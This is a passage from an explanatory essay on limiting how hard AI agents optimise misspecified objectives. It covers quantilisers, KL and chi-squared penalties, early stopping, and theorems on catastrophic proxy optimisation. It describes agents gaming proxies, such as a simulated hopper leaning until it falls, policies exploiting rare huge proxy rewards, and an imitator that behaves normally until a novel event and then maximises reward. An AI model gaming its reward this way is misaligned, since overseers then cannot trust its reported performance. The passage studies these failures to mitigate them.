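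This process is also riggable, because the official's choice of what to build determines which objective the official becomes confident in. If parks are cheaper to build than libraries, an official who knows how the process works has a reason to start with a park, just as the child has a reason to ask the mother.

An agent can still learn something about what it wants from its own behaviour when something other than its stated credences caused that behaviour. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two jobs may feel disappointed by the result, and the disappointment is evidence about what they wanted. To check whether its behaviour is evidence of this kind, the agent can ask whether it would have been less likely to behave that way if the other objective had been the right one.

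## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

An agent can stop learning while its objective is still partly wrong. If its designers can't correct the objective, they can still limit how hard the agent pursues it. The faulty spreadsheet from the town shows why this might help. It matched Ben's scores on all but one plan in a million, so it worked well for him in a search of a thousand plans but badly in a search of ten million.

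### Choosing at random from the best actions

A quantiliser, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

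Suppose people who do a certain job cause a disaster with probability 0.001, and a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 takes over. In the worst case, every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 per cent and these actions make up a tenth of that group, so the probability of disaster rises to 0.1. If disastrous actions rank no higher than others, the probability stays at 0.001. The upper limit of 0.1 holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are dangerous. But once q falls to 0.001, the limit rises to 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

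Now let the town official quantilise, using the faulty spreadsheet as the proxy and treating all feasible plans as equally likely.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a faulty plan | Ben's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 97.9 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.2 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 98.8 |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 10 | 90 |
| 0.000001 | Certain | Less than 0.1 |

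Most of the benefit comes before the risk becomes serious. The table also illustrates a warning in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

The random choice is essential. Some agents instead maximise a score that combines the proxy with how usual an action is, but *When to use quantilization* points out that they tend to settle on a single action. If a million actions were equally likely before, the chosen one becomes a million times as likely, and the expected harm could grow by the same factor. Best-of-n selection keeps some randomness and makes no answer more than n times as likely as before.

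### When quantilising gives the best guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the proxy and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. Carey otherwise assumes only that human demonstrators lose at most k from the hidden part on average. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how large the hidden part can be.

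If actions can be worse than they look but never better, quantilising is best. It guarantees the average proxy score of the top fraction, minus k/q. Suppose the demonstrations' proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.001. The guarantee is then

1 − q/2 − 0.001/q

This guarantee is highest, at about 0.955, when q is about 0.045. It is 0.895 when q is 0.01, and only 0.499 under pure imitation. If k were 0.5 or more, pure imitation would be best.

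If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full optimisation. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Suppose people use two actions equally often, and one has a hidden value of a million and the other has a hidden value of minus a million. The average is 0, so the demonstrations look harmless. But an agent that picks the second action 60 per cent of the time loses 200,000 on average, and this loss grows without limit as the hidden values get larger.

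*When to use quantilization* suggests that this last case applies to an AI with a fully general task, since its actions could have enormously good or bad effects. Quantilising suits narrower jobs, where success needs only a modest improvement on what people do.

Carey tested the method in three simulated games. In one, the true reward was for a hopping figure to stay up and move forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained on the proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilisers beat the full optimisers on true reward in all three games. They did much better than imitation in the hopping game, but only with a q of 0.01, and somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for one of those two, a pinball game. The quantilisers learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games and only approximated a true quantiliser, which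 may explain the mismatch between theory and results.

### Finding a distribution to trust

Human behaviour is the obvious source for the distribution, but an accurate model of a person may predict one action with near certainty. The top 1 per cent of the distribution then contains little except that action, so the agent does no better than it would by imitating the person. A vaguer model gives the agent more alternatives to choose from, but many of them are mistakes about what the person would do.

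The limit of 1/q applies to benefits as well as harms. If people would find a cure with probability one in a billion, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 finds it with probability at most one in ten million. So the method can make good results much more common if people sometimes achieve them, but good results that people almost never achieve remain unlikely.

Quantilisers have one advantage over agents that simply aim for a good enough score, which might build a maximiser because that is an effective way to reach the target. MIRI argues that a quantiliser would avoid this if building a maximiser were sufficiently unusual under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* gives a less optimistic view of agents that build or modify other agents, because a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successor a quantiliser.

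Repeated choices are a more serious weakness. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row, and a person takes each with probability 0.01. A person completes all ten with probability 10⁻²⁰. An agent that quantilises separately at each step, with a q of 0.01, could be certain to take all ten. If it quantilises once, over whole plans, the probability is at most 10⁻¹⁸. But then the agent can make any whole plan at most 100 times as likely as it would be for a person. If that increase is spread evenly over a plan of 1,000 decisions, each chosen action can be only about 0.5 per cent more likely than it would be for a person.

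*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that the costs of different decisions are independent. An efficient algorithm can then find the best policy. The assumption excludes cases where ten steps are each harmless alone but together cause a disaster.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models usually restrain training by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the model they started with:

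KL = sum of P × ln(P/Q)

Here Q is the original probability of each answer and P is the new one. If the penalty is β times this sum, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results. This is the Boltzmann optimiser with a power of 1/β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the result as a belief update, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards giving only its highest-scoring answers.

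A KL constraint limits the average of ln(P/Q), whereas a quantiliser limits the largest value of P/Q. For example, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, and can raise the probability of a disaster from 0.001 to at most 0.1. Other policies with the same KL divergence can raise it to about 0.75.

Heavy-tailed errors make this worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the original policy, some policy has both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. This policy behaves normally almost always but very rarely produces an answer with an enormous proxy reward.

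For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds any level t above 1 with probability 1/t³. The new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This increases the average proxy reward by about 15 in every row of this table.

| Level (t) | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
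| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

If true value has a light tail, a KL divergence close to 0 also keeps average true value close to where it started, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward must be error.

The penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of a true value that is light-tailed but unbounded. The average true value then grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that the useless policies exist, and training might instead find policies that also raise true value. Limiting the reward's range would rule out the useless policies, but it can create a new error. For instance, a trading agent might then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

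*Catastrophic Goodhart* tests which case applies in practice by measuring the scores of two reward models. Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. So were a smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 random strings, though Starling's scores for such strings were harder to classify. The paper also reports a direct search for strings that Starling would reward highly. The best one found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

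This is good evidence against an extreme tail in the range they searched, but it doesn't show that the penalty is enough. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, optimisation shouldn't lower the true score, but Gao and colleagues found that it did. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors depend on true value, and its reassuring theorem doesn't cover that case.

### When the reference policy is a learned imitation

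Designers usually have only a model that imitates the trusted policy, and an agent that stays close to the model may not stay close to the policy. Suppose the model imitates people but gives a probability of one in a thousand to an action they would never take. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of 0 from the model but an infinite KL divergence from the people's policy.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this matters most in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that assigns some probability to every computable pattern of behaviour, and more to simpler ones. One such pattern is to act as people do until some particular new event occurs, and then to maximise reward. The imitator's past data can't provide evidence against this pattern, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the pattern takes 20 more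 bits to describe than ordinary human behaviour does, the imitator assigns it about a millionth as much probability. The agent can then follow the pattern for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

More data helps surprisingly little, because the safe limit depends on the complexity of the simplest event still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

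Real language models are not ideal imitators, so the theorem is only suggestive about them. In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that the language model Mixtral seldom gave simple behaviours very low probability, and that an agent trained with a KL penalty exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they had no practical version to test.

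An overconfident reference policy causes the opposite problem: an agent may be penalised heavily for a small improvement. If two normal distributions have the same variance and their means differ by 0.1, their KL divergence is 0.5 when the variance is 0.01 and 5 when it is 0.001. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes experiments with a reference policy whose average actions achieved 60 per cent of the best performance. Reducing the policy's variance made the penalties very large and training unstable.

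### Preparing for the worst error

Another penalty uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of (P/Q − 1)² under the reference policy. This measure rises sharply when a policy makes a rare outcome vastly more likely. In the last row of the table above, the KL divergence is 0.0003 but the χ² divergence is about 100 million. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes there, and proves that true reward improves under suitable conditions. In its tests, this often gave a higher true reward than a KL penalty.

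Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar penalty by a different route. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, and maximise the lowest true reward consistent with this. If a policy raises the proxy by g, the true reward rises by at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

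with both rewards measured in standard deviations. The first term is the gain that the correlation predicts. The second is the harm if the rest of the true reward is as low as it can be wherever the agent has changed its behaviour. For a quantiliser with a normally distributed proxy and an r of 0.9, the formula gives:

| Fraction kept (q) | True gain if errors are normal and independent | Guaranteed gain |
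|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 2.40 | −1.78 |

A designer who wants to guard against the worst-case error should stop at about the top fifth of options, even though a much harder search would do better if the errors were normally distributed.

The guarantee also excludes actions the reference policy never takes, because the correlation contains no information about them and their worst case is unlimited. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier χ² method in five simulated environments, which is unsurprising because their method optimises the worst case. More informatively, they also report higher average rewards over a wide range of correlations.

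A worst-case rule is sensible only if the list of possibilities is sensible. Suppose the official considers Ada's weights, Ben's weights and a third candidate under which every unit of spending does 1 unit of harm. To maximise the lowest score, the official must spend nothing, even if the third candidate has a credence of one in a billion. If the official maximised the credence-weighted sum instead, they would still spend everything even if the third candidate had a credence of 1 per cent.

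Rostek (2010) analyses a less extreme approach, in which a decision-maker judges each action by a chosen quantile of its possible results, with the worst and best cases at either end. An official who uses the lowest 5 per cent mark would ignore the third candidate at a credence of 4 per cent and follow it completely at 6 per cent. This stops very unlikely candidates from affecting the decision, but the official would also ignore a warning with a 4 per cent chance of being right, however terrible the harm.

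### Stopping early

A designer can also let the agent optimise normally and stop it before the harm begins. Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. If the true objective is within θ degrees of the proxy, a change improves the true objective whenever its direction is less than 90 − θ degrees from the proxy's.

In the town, the angle between Ada's and Ben's weights is 6 degrees, so the official can safely follow any direction within 84 degrees of Ada's. The path from (30, 30) follows Ada's direction, so it is safe until the money runs out at about (51, 49). Exchanging libraries for parks after that is 87 degrees from her direction, so the official should stop, with a score of about 95 from both residents. Compared with continuing, stopping loses 5 points if Ada's weights were right all along and saves 5 if Ben's were. If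 the official knew that the true weights were within 2 degrees of Ada's, any direction within 88 degrees of hers would be safe, including the exchange, and there would be no reason to stop.

Often nobody knows such an angle. Developers can instead check samples of the agent's work against human judgement and stop when quality falls. If the checks are accurate, this catches the gradual declines that Gao and colleagues measured. When the decline is sudden, the checks may come too late. In the earlier example of a proxy with a narrow spike, true value fell from 0.94 at a power of 100 to 0.31 at 200. Checking also doesn't help if the first sign of harm is irreversible.

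A comment under *When to use quantilization* suggests capping the incentive instead. If teachers earn a bonus for reaching a certain test score and nothing more for exceeding it, good teachers who care about real learning can reach the target without teaching to the test. The cap only reduces the problem, because weak teachers still have a reason to game the test.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

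*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that restraint is necessary for any sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes. Its definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the world or about what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The "primordial value" is the best expected result of fully optimising an objective that contains no information about what people want. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something worthless.

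They assume that the contemporary value is much higher than the primordial one, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two. Behaviour that is merely useless is therefore safe, and only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

Their main theorem gives the least information about people's true objective that a proxy must contain if an agent that fully optimises it is to avoid catastrophe. It is the product of two factors:

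(1/a) × D

D is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The other factor depends on a, the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring a given one about. The designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a thousand will be possible, the designer needs about a thousand safe ones.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, the primordial value (plus an allowance for its variation) is 0.001, and a is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is about the plain text of 500 long books. Marklund and colleagues expect it to need far more. They describe an outcome as a full record of everything a coding agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and multiply this by millions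 or billions of alternatives. For D itself to reach a terabyte, a random objective would have to be so bad that its primordial value starts with trillions of zeros after the decimal point. Neither input is a measurement, so the argument doesn't support any particular number.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. This is false of human values. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that the number of alternatives stays just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

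The argument depends mostly on that last step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. If they are all possible or impossible together, the designer still needs about a million groups in reserve. If their chances are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is possible, and the multiplier falls from a million to about 1.6. Real outcomes are surely somewhere in between. A group as broad as "the town gets a decent library" contains so many outcomes that a capable agent could nearly always achieve one of them.

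Another assumption is that what people value is independent of which outcomes are possible. But people already know that a future much like the present is acceptable and usually possible, and a designer could use this knowledge, though an agent might still satisfy a written description of "much like the present" in some terrible way. The theorem also requires the objective to stay fixed once the agent starts to learn about the world. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this requirement by letting the agent keep learning what people want.

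They then prove that limited capability can beat both extremes, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and maximises

λ × proxy reward − KL divergence from that starting point

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At a λ of 0, the agent achieves the contemporary value. With unlimited pressure and a proxy that contains too little information, it causes a catastrophe under the conditions of the first theorem. Between these, for any positive allowance of information, however small, there are some proxy and some λ that do better than the contemporary value. The one condition is that the uninformed policies must sometimes differ in true value.

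A little pressure helps when the proxy has even a slight positive correlation with true value among those policies, because shifting probability towards the higher-scoring ones raises the average true value at first. But this result is weak, since a proxy with a negative correlation does harm from the start, and even with a positive correlation the improvement could be tiny. The theorem also gives no method for finding the right λ.

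### The cost of restraint

In the town, restraint sacrifices little, because keeping the top 1 per cent of plans already gives Ben 97.9 out of 100. Under competition, the same restraint can be a severe disadvantage. Suppose two firms draw designs from the same distribution, and the customer buys only the best one. A firm that stops at 100 candidates will beat a firm that tries 10,000 only about 1 per cent of the time, even if the difference in quality is too small for anyone to care about. A developer in that position has a strong reason to search harder, and the risk may fall mostly on other people. Restraint is therefore easier to keep up where a plan doesn't have to be the best available, or where competitors accept the same limit.

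To choose how far an agent should optimise, a developer needs to know how often the trusted human behaviour causes harm, and rare harms take a long time to measure. Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that people cause a certain disaster less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without one. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 can make the disaster up to 100 times as likely as it is with people. To guarantee that its risk stays below one in 1,000, people's own rate must be below one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 disaster-free cases to establish with the same confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open problem how a quantilising agent could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience.

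An agent with several candidate objectives can also watch for the point at which they stop agreeing. In the town, that happens when the money runs out, and the official can stop there without knowing whose weights are right. But this works only if the candidates have different faults. If they all share the spreadsheet's fault, they will agree on a plan that provides almost nothing.
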